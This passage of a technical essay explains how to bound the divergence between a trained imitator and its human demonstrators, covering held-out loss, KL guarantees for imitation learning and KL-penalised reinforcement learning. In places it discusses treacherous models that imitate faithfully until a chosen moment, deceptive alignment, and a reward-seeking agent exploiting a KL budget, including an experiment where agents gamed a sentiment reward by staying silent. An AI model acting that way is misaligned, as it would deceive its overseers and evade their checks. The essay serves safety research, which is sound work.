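# Estimating how far a trained imitator is from its human demonstrators

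## What held-out loss measures, and the part that is unknown

Imitation learning trains a neural network on records of what people did, so that it behaves similarly in new situations. Most large language models start out this way, learning in pretraining to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. The usual score for such a network is its held-out loss, which measures how badly it predicts human behaviour that was left out of its training. This score matters for safety because, under several theorems, an imitator is roughly as safe to run as the trusted person it copies, provided that the gap between the two is below some small number, epsilon. The gap cannot be calculated from held-out loss alone, because the loss is the sum of the gap and the person's own unpredictability, which nobody knows.

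The *demonstrator* is the person or population whose behaviour the network copies. Mathematically, the demonstrator is a probability distribution that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible next action. The *imitator* is the trained network, which is also a probability distribution. Anyone with the network can read its probabilities and draw as many samples as they like, but a person supplies only actions, usually one per situation. The *context* is everything that comes before the next action. For someone halfway through answering a letter, it includes the letter and the half-written answer. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so for them the next action is the next token.

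### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

Suppose a person answers a certain question "yes" half the time, "no" a quarter of the time and "maybe" a quarter of the time. The surprise of an answer with probability p is −ln p, so "yes" carries a surprise of 0.69 and each of the others 1.39. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprise to a predictor that knows the true probabilities:

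H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over all possible answers x. This person's entropy is 1.040 nats. A fair coin has 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a person who always gives the same answer has zero.

Now let an imitator give the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average surprise at what the person really says is the *cross-entropy*:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

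Here p is still the demonstrator and q is the imitator. The result is 1.156 nats, which is 0.117 more than the entropy. That excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. Putting the demonstrator first gives the *forward KL*, which averages over human behaviour and is 0.117 nats in the example. Putting the imitator first gives the *reverse KL*, which averages over the imitator's behaviour and is 0.099 nats. The difference can be much larger. If the imitator put 0.7 on "yes", 0.3 on "no" and nothing on "maybe", the reverse KL would be only 0.290 nats, but the forward KL would be infinite because the person sometimes answers "maybe".

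*Total variation distance* is symmetric and easier to picture. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, and it equals half the summed differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The first imitator is at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.2 from the person. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that a detector guessing which of two equally likely sources produced a text has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV), even if it knows both distributions perfectly, because the distributions overlap. At a distance of 0.2, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time after a single answer.

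### One loss, many explanations

To compute held-out loss, an engineer takes human text that the network did not train on, looks up the probability the network gave to each token that the person actually wrote, and averages the negative logarithms. With enough text this average settles at the cross-entropy. The identity that follows from it needs one line of algebra. For any token x,

−ln q(x) = −ln p(x) + ln [p(x) / q(x)]

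Averaged over human behaviour, the first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy and the second is the forward KL. So

held-out loss = entropy of the demonstrator + forward KL from demonstrator to imitator

When the context varies, as it does in real text, each term is an average over contexts. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss in this form and call the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. The split is not specific to language, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies it to networks that generate jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions.

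Measurement gives only the sum. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 925 stories posted on Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. An imitator that gave equal probability to the same 13 words at every step would have almost the same loss, ln 13 or 2.565, for any person who used only those words, however they chose among them.

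| What the person does (figures in nats per token) | Entropy | Forward KL | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 13 words equally often, at random | 2.565 | 0 | 2.565 |
| Uses only two of them, equally often, at random | 0.693 | 1.872 | 2.565 |
| Always uses the same one | 0 | 2.565 | 2.565 |

In the first row the imitator is perfect, and in the last the whole loss is divergence, the most possible for an imitator with a loss of 2.565. With only 13 words and one situation, an observer could find out which row applies by counting how often the person chooses each word. Counting does not work for real text, because a context of any length hardly ever occurs twice, so the record holds only one human continuation for each.

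Neither the entropy nor the KL can be negative here, so a loss of 2.56 means that each lies between 0 and 2.56. Zhong and colleagues accordingly treat their figure as an upper bound on the entropy of the stories. An upper bound on the entropy can't show that the KL is tiny, because the entropy could be lower and the KL correspondingly larger.

### From tokens to whole replies

A person who relies on an imitator cares about whole letters, plans or conversations more than about single tokens. The chain rule connects the two scales. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log-ratio of demonstrator to imitator for the whole text is the sum of the log-ratios at each step. Taking the average gives

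KL(whole text) = average over texts from p of Σ KL(next token, given the text so far)

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this to estimate the divergence between two networks. A direct calculation would have to sum over infinitely many strings, but the divergence at a single step is a finite sum over the vocabulary. That sum requires both sets of probabilities, which are available for two networks but not for a human demonstrator, whose probabilities are unknown at every step.

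In the formula, the text so far comes from whichever distribution is listed first. In the forward KL, that is the person, so each step measures how well the imitator would continue text the person wrote. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same rule with the network under training listed first, in which case the network wrote the text so far, including any earlier oddities.

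The per-token divergences add up, so errors too small to notice in one token become large over a reply. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin at every step, and the imitator's coin lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.0204 nats per toss, or about 10 nats over 500 tosses. If the imitator's coin lands heads 51% of the time, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats per toss, but it still reaches 0.1 nats over 500 tosses.

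Suppose a network answers letters in place of one person, each reply runs to 500 tokens, and the forward KL must not exceed 0.01 nats per reply. Spread evenly over the tokens, that limit is 0.00002 nats per token. To meet it, the coin-tossing imitator would have to keep its coin's probability of heads between roughly 49.7% and 50.3%.

Length in bytes is also useful, because networks split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report four to five characters per token, depending on the model and the kind of text. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, assembled a training corpus of 889 million tokens in 3.64 gigabytes, or about 4.1 bytes per token. At 4.5 bytes per token, a 500-token reply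 is 2,250 bytes long.

These numbers are illustrative, and another theorem or job would need different ones. With an epsilon of 0.01 nats, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL, or about 0.07, by Pinsker's inequality. The best possible detector, shown one reply and asked whether the person or the network wrote it, would therefore be right at most 53.5% of the time.

At 2.56 nats per token, the loss on a reply totals 1,280 nats, and the whole allowance is one part in 128,000 of that. Finding the KL by subtracting the person's entropy from the loss would require knowing that entropy to about the same precision. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the entropy of web text at 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, a range of about 165 nats over 2,250 bytes.

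### Whose entropy, given what?

The demonstrator's entropy is hard to find, and it is a fixed number only after someone has decided who the demonstrator is and what counts as context.

Suppose one colleague always answers a certain question "yes", another always answers "no", and each is equally likely to reply. The answer has an entropy of 0.693 nats if we don't know who will reply, and zero if we do. An imitator that answers "yes" half the time copies the pair perfectly, with a KL of zero, but is 0.693 nats away from each colleague individually.

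Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe pretrained language models in these terms. The human distribution over the next remark is a mixture over speakers and their emotions, beliefs and goals. A long personal context narrows down the possible speakers more than a short one does. A few demographic facts don't narrow them down much, because many different people share those facts. There is also no natural population to use as a default. Schnell argues that no canonical distribution of human writing exists: a mathematician's proof and a schoolchild's exam answer don't come from one stable source. Zhong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since they found lower loss on children's stories than on general fiction, and higher loss on poetry.

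Knowing who wrote a text can make it much easier to predict. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on social media posts by people absent from the training data. One version treated each message on its own and had a loss of 3.88 nats per token. The other also carried forward a summary of the same author's earlier messages and had a loss of 3.26. The difference of 0.62 nats per token comes to about 310 nats over 500 tokens, but it is only a rough guide to how far the entropy drops, because both figures are losses and the two networks also differed in design.

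There is no obvious point at which to cut off the context. Scheibner and colleagues found that on ordinary web text, predictions were still improving when the preceding text reached about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. *Human Language Modeling* allows for a state that changes from one message to the next, because people's moods change. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) examines how much the past posts of a person's friends help predict that person's next words.

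Each widening of the context moves the boundary inside the loss. Let the person's mood and private notes affect the reply, and let the imitator have access to neither. The loss then has three parts:

loss = entropy given context, mood and notes + information that mood and notes carry about the reply + KL from the person as seen through the context alone

If the target is the person as someone with only the letter would know them, the middle part counts as entropy, and a perfect imitator is possible. If the target is the person in today's mood with today's notes on the desk, the middle part counts as divergence, and no amount of training on letters and replies will remove it. The measured loss is the same in both cases. If the target were a person at one moment with every influence on them specified, the entropy could shrink to almost nothing, and nearly all of the 1,280 nats would count as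 divergence. A limit of 0.01 nats per reply therefore has no definite meaning unless the demonstrator and the imitator's inputs are specified.

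## What an imitation guarantee requires: direction, unit and size of epsilon

A limit on divergence needs a direction, because forward and reverse KL permit different failures. It also needs a unit, because 0.01 nats per reply allows far more total divergence than 0.01 nats over a network's entire deployment. How small the limit must be depends on which events it has to prevent and how reliably.

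### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most proofs about imitation have assumed that the world resets after each attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops that assumption. Its imitator learns as it acts and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight, with the weights summing to one. The list can be infinite as long as it is countable, so it could include every computer program that describes a way of behaving. At each step, the imitator does the following:

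1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. A model gains weight if it gave those actions high probability.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer picks α in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
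4. It acts with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a person answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the top set contains the correct model of this person and a wrong one that gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The lowest probabilities for the three answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves a 20% chance of a query. Someone who sees only the answers will see "yes" 60% of the time. The imitator acting alone contributes 50%, and the person contributes the other 10% by answering "yes" to half of the queries. "No" appears 25% of the time and "maybe" 15%.

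No answer is more than 1.2 times as likely from the imitator as from the person. In general, the factor is at most 1 + θ, provided that the correct model is in the top set. The theorems depend on this bound, which also means that an action the person would never take has zero probability under the imitator.

The proviso requires that the correct model be on the list, which is the *realizability* assumption, and that it stay in the top set. Theorem 2 shows that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the correct model's prior weight. So α should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w, which the designer has to estimate without knowing which model is correct. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. They accept that realizability is infeasible in many settings, since a computational model of a person will always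 differ somewhat from the person.

Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL, from imitator to demonstrator, over the whole of the first t steps:

KL ≤ t^(2/3) × [|A| (24/w + 12)]^(1/3) / [α (1 − α/w)²] − ln(1 − α/w)

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound holds if the correct model stays in the top set and if the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the divergence per step shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced this work, asked how much data would bring the total divergence down to epsilon. A co-author replied that no amount of data would take the bound to zero.

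Theorem 5 covers bad events. Let b be the probability that the event happens in the first t steps with the demonstrator in charge. Let a be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the correct model is in the top set. A step in the proof gives the relation in its simplest form:

a ≤ b × exp(C / a^(1/3))

C is the large first term of Theorem 4, without the factor (1 − α/w)². As b shrinks to zero, the largest possible a also shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly.

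### The theorem's number in a small example

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on a fictional travel agency job, in which an employee sends restaurant requirements for three clients. Each message answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee answers "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 12 unknown probabilities, and so 3^12 or 531,441 candidate models. The 17 actions are the 16 possible messages and doing nothing, which is for when no client needs a restaurant. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single recommendation without one.

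With α set to 10^−14, the imitator ran for 2^15 (32,768) steps on each of 20 random seeds. It asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests on three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times per run, so the employee handled only about 4% of these requests.

The quantities in Theorem 4 are all known here. If the models start with equal weights, w is 1/531,441, and the chance that the correct model ever leaves the top set is at most about 5 in a billion. The bound on the divergence is then

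1,024 × 601 × 10^14 ≈ 6 × 10^19 nats

where 1,024 is t^(2/3), 601 is the cube root and 10^14 is 1/α. This is useless as an epsilon. Since θ is never more than 1, the factor of 1 + θ already keeps the divergence below one nat per step, or 32,768 nats over the run. The theorem's figure would drop below that trivial limit only in a run of more than 10^50 steps. Theorem 5 fares no better, since it restricts only events with a probability below exp(−6 × 10^19) under the employee. The least likely sequence of events that could happen at the agency in 32,768 steps has a probability of about exp(−235,000), so the theorem restricts only events that the employee would make impossible.

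An intermediate step in the proof gives a much smaller bound. The divergence at each step is at most θ, so the total is at most the expected number of queries, apart from a negligible correction. This total is at most about 487 nats, roughly 10^17 times smaller than the theorem's figure. The theorem's figure is larger because the next step of the proof replaces the actual number of queries with a worst case that depends on α and w. In that worst case, the list is full of wrong models that each differ from the correct one at only a single moment, so the imitator needs a separate query to expose each one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better proof could tighten the bound.

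People disagree about how bad things would get with realistic models. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was worried about treacherous models, which imitate well until a chosen moment. If the correct model took a trillion bits to describe, the commenter would not be surprised if an effective treacherous model took 100 bits fewer. There could then be about 2^100 treacherous models, and the number of queries might grow in proportion. The co-author thought that wrong models would mostly fail in large batches, and expected treacherous models to have longer descriptions than the correct one because they have to work out both what the person would do and when to depart from it.

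Even 487 nats would be very little evidence about safety by itself. By the calculation in the next section, a reverse KL that large doesn't limit an event's probability under the imitator unless its probability under the employee is below about 10^−211. The divergence can be this large even though no client quit, because nats don't distinguish harmless differences, such as suggesting photogenic restaurants slightly too often, from harmful ones.

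If realizability holds, anyone who runs this algorithm can count its queries to work out roughly how far it can have strayed. A trained neural network has no explicit list of models and no top set, so it has no such count. The theorems therefore don't supply an epsilon for a network, and someone would have to measure its divergence directly. A commenter in the same discussion thought most of the danger lies in the ways ordinary network training differs from ideal Bayesian updating.

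### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose that someone has measured a network's divergence from a person and found it to be at most ε per reply. Let a bad reply have probability b from the person and a from the network. Sorting all possible replies into "bad" and "not bad" throws information away, and this can never increase the KL in either direction. The divergence between the two-way splits is therefore also at most ε:

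reverse KL: a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ ε

forward KL: b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] ≤ ε

For a given b, the largest a that satisfies the inequality is the worst the network can do. With ε at 0.01 nats, the results are:

| Probability of a bad reply from the person | Highest from the network if reverse KL ≤ 0.01 | Highest from the network if forward KL ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
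| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Never | 0 | 1.0% |

A network can reach these limits if it copies the person perfectly, except that it makes all bad replies more likely by the same factor and all other replies less likely by another.

Forward KL averages over the person's replies, so a reply that the person almost never gives hardly affects it. If the network gives such replies with probability a but otherwise matches the person, the forward KL is about −ln(1 − a), or roughly a when a is small. A forward KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows the network to give arbitrary replies about 1% of the time, including ones the person would never give.

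Reverse KL weights each bad reply by how often the network gives it, and the weight grows as the person becomes less likely to give it. If the person gives a bad reply with probability b, a limit of ε lets the network give it with probability roughly ε divided by ln(1/b). The logarithm makes this protection weaker than it sounds. When b is one in a billion, a limit of 0.01 nats still lets the network give the bad reply about 800,000 times as often as the person, and is only about 13 times stricter than the same limit on forward KL. The limit rules out a reply completely only if the person would never give it. For fairly common faults, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters.

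An epsilon of 0.01 nats per reply is thus a loose safeguard against disasters. If humans cause a disaster in one in a billion replies, guaranteeing that the imitator does so in fewer than one in a million requires a reverse KL of at most 0.000006 nats per reply, or a forward KL of at most 0.000001.

The limits also add up over replies. A network that diverges by the full 0.01 nats on each of 1,000 replies has a total divergence of 10 nats. If the person has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in each reply, their chance over 1,000 replies is about one in a million. The network's chance of causing at least one disaster could be over 99.99% if the 10 nats are forward KL, or about 76% if they are reverse KL. To keep the total at 0.01 nats, the limit per reply would have to be 0.00001 nats. A guarantee therefore has to specify how many replies its epsilon covers. Theorem 4 covers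 all of the imitator's steps up to step t.

### Why training and loss concern forward KL

Held-out loss contains the forward KL but not the reverse KL. Calculating the reverse KL requires the probability that the person would have written each of the network's replies, and nobody knows how likely the person was to answer a letter with a particular sequence of 500 tokens.

Ideal Bayesian learning also guarantees only a small forward KL. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its candidate models by weight, whereas the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda takes the lowest probability. The average includes the correct model with weight w, so it gives every possible sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. The log-ratio of demonstrator to imitator therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence, and neither does forward KL, which is the average of that log-ratio. At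 the travel agency, an imitator that learned by watching the employee would have a total forward KL of at most ln 531,441, or 13.2 nats, over any number of steps.

The ratio in the other direction has no similar limit, because the wrong models in the average can give probability to things the person would never do. For the client who always wants a Michelin star, an averaging imitator with equal starting weights on 1/3, 2/3 and 1 asks for a star with probability 2/3. It therefore leaves out the star in a third of its first recommendations, and the client quits. The reverse KL is infinite because the person would never leave out the star.

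The difference matters most when developers use an imitator as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which trains a network to get high scores from a reward function. A common safeguard is to penalise the new network for its KL divergence from the imitator, in the hope that this also keeps it close to people. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can stay close to the imitator without staying close to people. Its Proposition 1 states that KL has no triangle inequality, so two policies can each be within ε of a third, however small ε is, and still be infinitely far from each other.

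The proof needs only one yes-or-no action. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose a trusted person never takes the action but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, which is below ε. Suppose the new network behaves exactly like the imitator. The KL from the network to the imitator is then zero, but the KL from the network to the person is infinite, because the network sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

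Their Theorem 1 describes how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful Bayesian imitator can't rule out that the person would start to behave in some new and simple way, so it keeps some probability on every simple behaviour, including maximising the reward. The agent can wait for an event that has never happened before and then switch to a near-optimal plan. The resulting KL divergence from the imitator depends on the length of the program needed to specify the reward, the event and one further number. More human data increases this divergence only extremely slowly, as the simplest events stop being unprecedented.

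Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded them for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and gave each agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment classifier scored silence as neutral, a safe 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because Mixtral predicts more empty turns once a conversation has several.

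A budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt a behaviour that the imitator shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that a teacher repeatedly meets remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. So they guessed that the agent was more than 10 nats from people, although it was at most 10 nats from Mixtral. This is a judgement, since they couldn't measure the human probability. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was a simple behaviour for reasons other than maximising the reward.

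Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the policy it has to stay near is perfectly trustworthy. If those actions are dangerous, the agent shifts all the probability the limit allows to them.

They propose measuring the agent's KL from the 2022 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set gives it. As long as the correct model is in that set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The agent's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. No one yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained networks might substitute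 for the top set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

### The argument without an epsilon

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. Their argument doesn't require measuring how far an imitator diverges from humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people better than that. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe must carefully justify every step of their reasoning.

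Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. In several of these, some part of the imitator takes over its output. In what they call the deceptive alignment argument, a goal-directed part of the network imitates people during training to avoid being altered, and pursues its own aims later. They reply that such a part's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of another part that works out what a human would do. A constant "yes" could do that job as well, so training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They grant that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

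Another argument, which they trace to David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" can be a simpler description of human actions than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue X more thoroughly than any human would. They answer that no human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of success, and that a system clever enough to do so could distinguish optimal behavior from human behavior.

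One objection to the main argument is that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could. History is therefore weak evidence of what people would do with that ability, and some would surely use it. One reply is that a faithful imitator of humans would lack the ability too, but then its safety comes partly from its limited power and would weaken if it were much faster than people or ran in millions of copies. The argument about extinction is stronger, since few people would want extinction whatever power they had.

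The argument also covers only systems that do nothing but imitate, which excludes language models that have gone through reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement learners that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

Defining "imitates well" is a harder problem. A catastrophe is easy to tell from human behaviour once it has happened, but an imitator with a small chance of causing one is hard to tell from a human. Suppose a network copies a person perfectly, except that one reply in 10,000 is a disaster that the person would never cause. Its forward KL is 0.0001 nats per reply, a hundredth of the 0.01 allowed, and the flaw would raise a held-out loss of 1,280 nats by only that amount.

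## Measuring held-out loss, and what it shows without knowing the entropy

A rise of 0.0001 nats in a loss of 1,280 nats is too small to measure. Much larger flaws would go unnoticed too, because human replies vary so much that the average loss is noisy. A careful measurement can still prove that a network is far from the people it imitates, even if nobody knows the entropy of their replies.

### The procedure

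For the network that answers letters, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Collect letters and the person's own replies, all written after the developers finished gathering training data. The letters should be typical of the job the network will do.
2. Give the network each letter, along with anything else it will have at work. Add up −ln q over every token of the person's reply, including the marker that ends it.
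3. Average these totals over all the replies. For comparisons with other networks, also divide the total loss by the total number of bytes.
4. Calculate a confidence interval, counting each whole reply as one observation.

The replies have to be new because a network may have memorised old ones, and its loss on memorised text can fall below the person's entropy. Even a little memorisation can spoil the result. If the network had memorised one reply in 10,000, and its loss on each of those were 1,280 nats lower as a result, its average loss would fall by 0.128 nats, about 13 times the 0.01 nats allowed.

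Scheibner and colleagues used BBC news articles partly because they are dated, so a researcher can pick ones that a network can't have trained on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took web pages from an August 2026 crawl and kept those that mentioned a date between June and August. They point out that mentioning a date doesn't prove when a page was published, and that new pages can contain old quotations and boilerplate. Language models also write some of the new text on the web, and that text isn't evidence of how people write.

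One sign of contamination is that a network's advantage over other networks is larger on old public text than on new text of the same kind. Another is that its loss is far lower on a passage than on a close paraphrase, while other networks have about the same loss on both. Long runs of near-certain predictions are weaker evidence. Scheibner and colleagues found that a small model, OLMo 2 1B, made near-certain predictions for a growing share of tokens in ordinary web text as the context got longer.

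Comparing losses on two different collections also doesn't show whether a network has memorised one of them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored five large networks on both the August 2026 pages and C4, a collection of web text from 2019. All five had lower loss on the new pages, the opposite of what memorising C4 would produce, but the new pages may have been easier to predict.

The kind of text matters as much as its date. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) measures loss separately on 585 kinds of text, from the *New York Times* to a Reddit forum on depression, because a low loss on one kind may not carry over to another. A low loss on web pages is therefore poor evidence that the loss on letters will be low.

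Multiplying bits per byte by 0.693 gives nats per byte. Even a loss per byte slightly overstates the network's loss on the text itself, because a text can usually be split into tokens in several ways and the measurement counts only the standard split.

Whole replies are the right unit for the confidence interval because the tokens in a reply aren't independent. A letter on an unusual subject can make the entire reply hard to predict, so an interval that treated the reply's 500 tokens as separate observations would be too narrow. In their tests of calibration, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues handle this by resampling whole documents. They repeatedly draw a new set at random from the original documents, allowing repeats, and see how much the result changes.

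### How many replies it takes

Suppose the loss on a reply has a standard deviation of 100 nats. This is plausible. If the surprise of each token had a standard deviation of 2.56 nats, the same as its average, the total over 500 independent tokens would have a standard deviation of 57 nats, and differences between easy and hard letters would add to that.

For n independent replies, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 100/√n. With 100 replies it is about 20 nats, with 10,000 about 2 nats, and with a million about 0.2 nats. A margin of 0.005 nats, half of the epsilon, requires

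n = (1.96 × 100 / 0.005)² ≈ 1.5 billion replies

At ten minutes per reply, one person would have to write continuously for about 29,000 years. Even if the standard deviation were 57 nats, it would take 500 million replies. The person's entropy would still be unknown afterward.

Almost all of the noise comes from the person's unpredictability, −ln p(x), and very little from the log-ratio ln [p(x)/q(x)]. If the forward KL is 0.01 nats and the network differs from the person only slightly on every reply, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats. Someone who knew the person's probabilities could average the log-ratio alone and reach the same margin with about 3,000 replies. Nobody knows those probabilities, but comparing two networks also removes the person's part of the loss.

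### Lower bounds from a better network

Let q₁ be the network under test and q₂ be any other network, and measure both on the same replies. The person's entropy is the same in both losses, so it cancels in the difference:

loss(q₁) − loss(q₂) = KL(p‖q₁) − KL(p‖q₂)

The last term can't be negative, so the forward KL of the network under test is at least its loss minus the other network's loss. If the other network's loss is 15 nats lower per reply, the network under test is at least 15 nats from the person, and the other network may be far from the person as well.

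Much of the noise also cancels, because a strange reply usually raises both losses. If we also assume that the difference between the losses has a standard deviation of 10 nats per reply, about 400 replies are enough to measure the average difference to within 1 nat.

The rival predictor must not have trained on the test replies, since memorising them could bring its loss below the entropy. It also needs the same context as the network under test, or it might have a lower loss only because it had extra information, such as the person's private notes.

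Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of two large networks, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. "Base" means that the networks were pretrained but did not get the later training that turns them into assistants. With contexts of at most 512 bytes, Kimi had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek 0.682. The gap is 0.0307 nats per byte, or about 69 nats over the 2,250 bytes of a reply. If Kimi hadn't trained on the text, DeepSeek is at least 69 nats from the people who wrote it, almost 7,000 times the 0.01 nats allowed.

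That condition is doubtful, since the text appears to come from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection that either network could have trained on. On the August 2026 pages, where the networks could use up to about 1,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek had the lower loss. The order might have changed because of memorisation, the kind of text or the longer context. Whatever the cause, a lower bound applies only to the text and context length used to compute it.

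The August 2026 pages give lower bounds for several other networks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base as the rival:

| Network | Loss (nats per byte) | Minimum forward KL over 2,250 bytes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 138 |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.385 | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.374 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 72 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 43 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | none |

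These figures are estimates from only 96 documents, so the smallest gap needs a confidence interval before it can count as proof. Also, the entropy cancels only approximately, because networks with different tokenizers can stop at slightly different points in a document. The larger bounds are thousands of times epsilon, so those networks could be within 0.01 nats of the writers only if the errors were large.

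The table gives no bound for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base because no other network in it has a lower loss. Its forward KL could be anywhere from zero to its entire loss, about 751 nats over 2,250 bytes.

A group of similar networks can give a bound even without a stronger network to compare them with. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine networks by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to sum to one. The combined network's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. In any context, the improvement over that average is the same whichever token the person chooses, so the person's unpredictability adds no noise to it.

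Three 9.7-billion-parameter networks from the Delphi family, trained with different random seeds, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Combining them reduced the loss to 0.435. Their average distance from the writers is therefore at least 24 nats over 2,250 bytes. The true figure could be much higher, because combining networks doesn't remove the errors they share.

A single better network is enough to refute a claim that the imitator is close to its demonstrators, but failing to find one doesn't establish closeness, because a much better network might still be possible. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the lowest possible loss by extrapolating from networks of different sizes, which requires further assumptions.

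### The calibration check

Another test compares a network's held-out loss with the entropy of its own predictions. The entropy at each step is the average loss the network would have if people chose tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigns. For a perfect imitator, the average of this entropy over contexts from human text equals the held-out loss. An evaluator can calculate both from the network's probabilities and the human text, so a clear mismatch shows that the imitator is imperfect.

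A match proves much less, because it occurs whenever the network is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities are right on average. For example, across all the contexts in which it gives a token a 70% chance, people choose that token 70% of the time. The full condition covers the probabilities of all tokens together.

Suppose a person answers letters, always saying "yes" to customers and "no" to suppliers, and each group sends half the letters. A network that ignores the letter and gives both answers a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Its loss and its own entropy are both 0.693 nats. But the person's entropy given the letter is zero, so the whole loss is divergence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point with a network that predicts every token from its overall frequency in the language and ignores the preceding tokens.

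They show that for a calibrated network,

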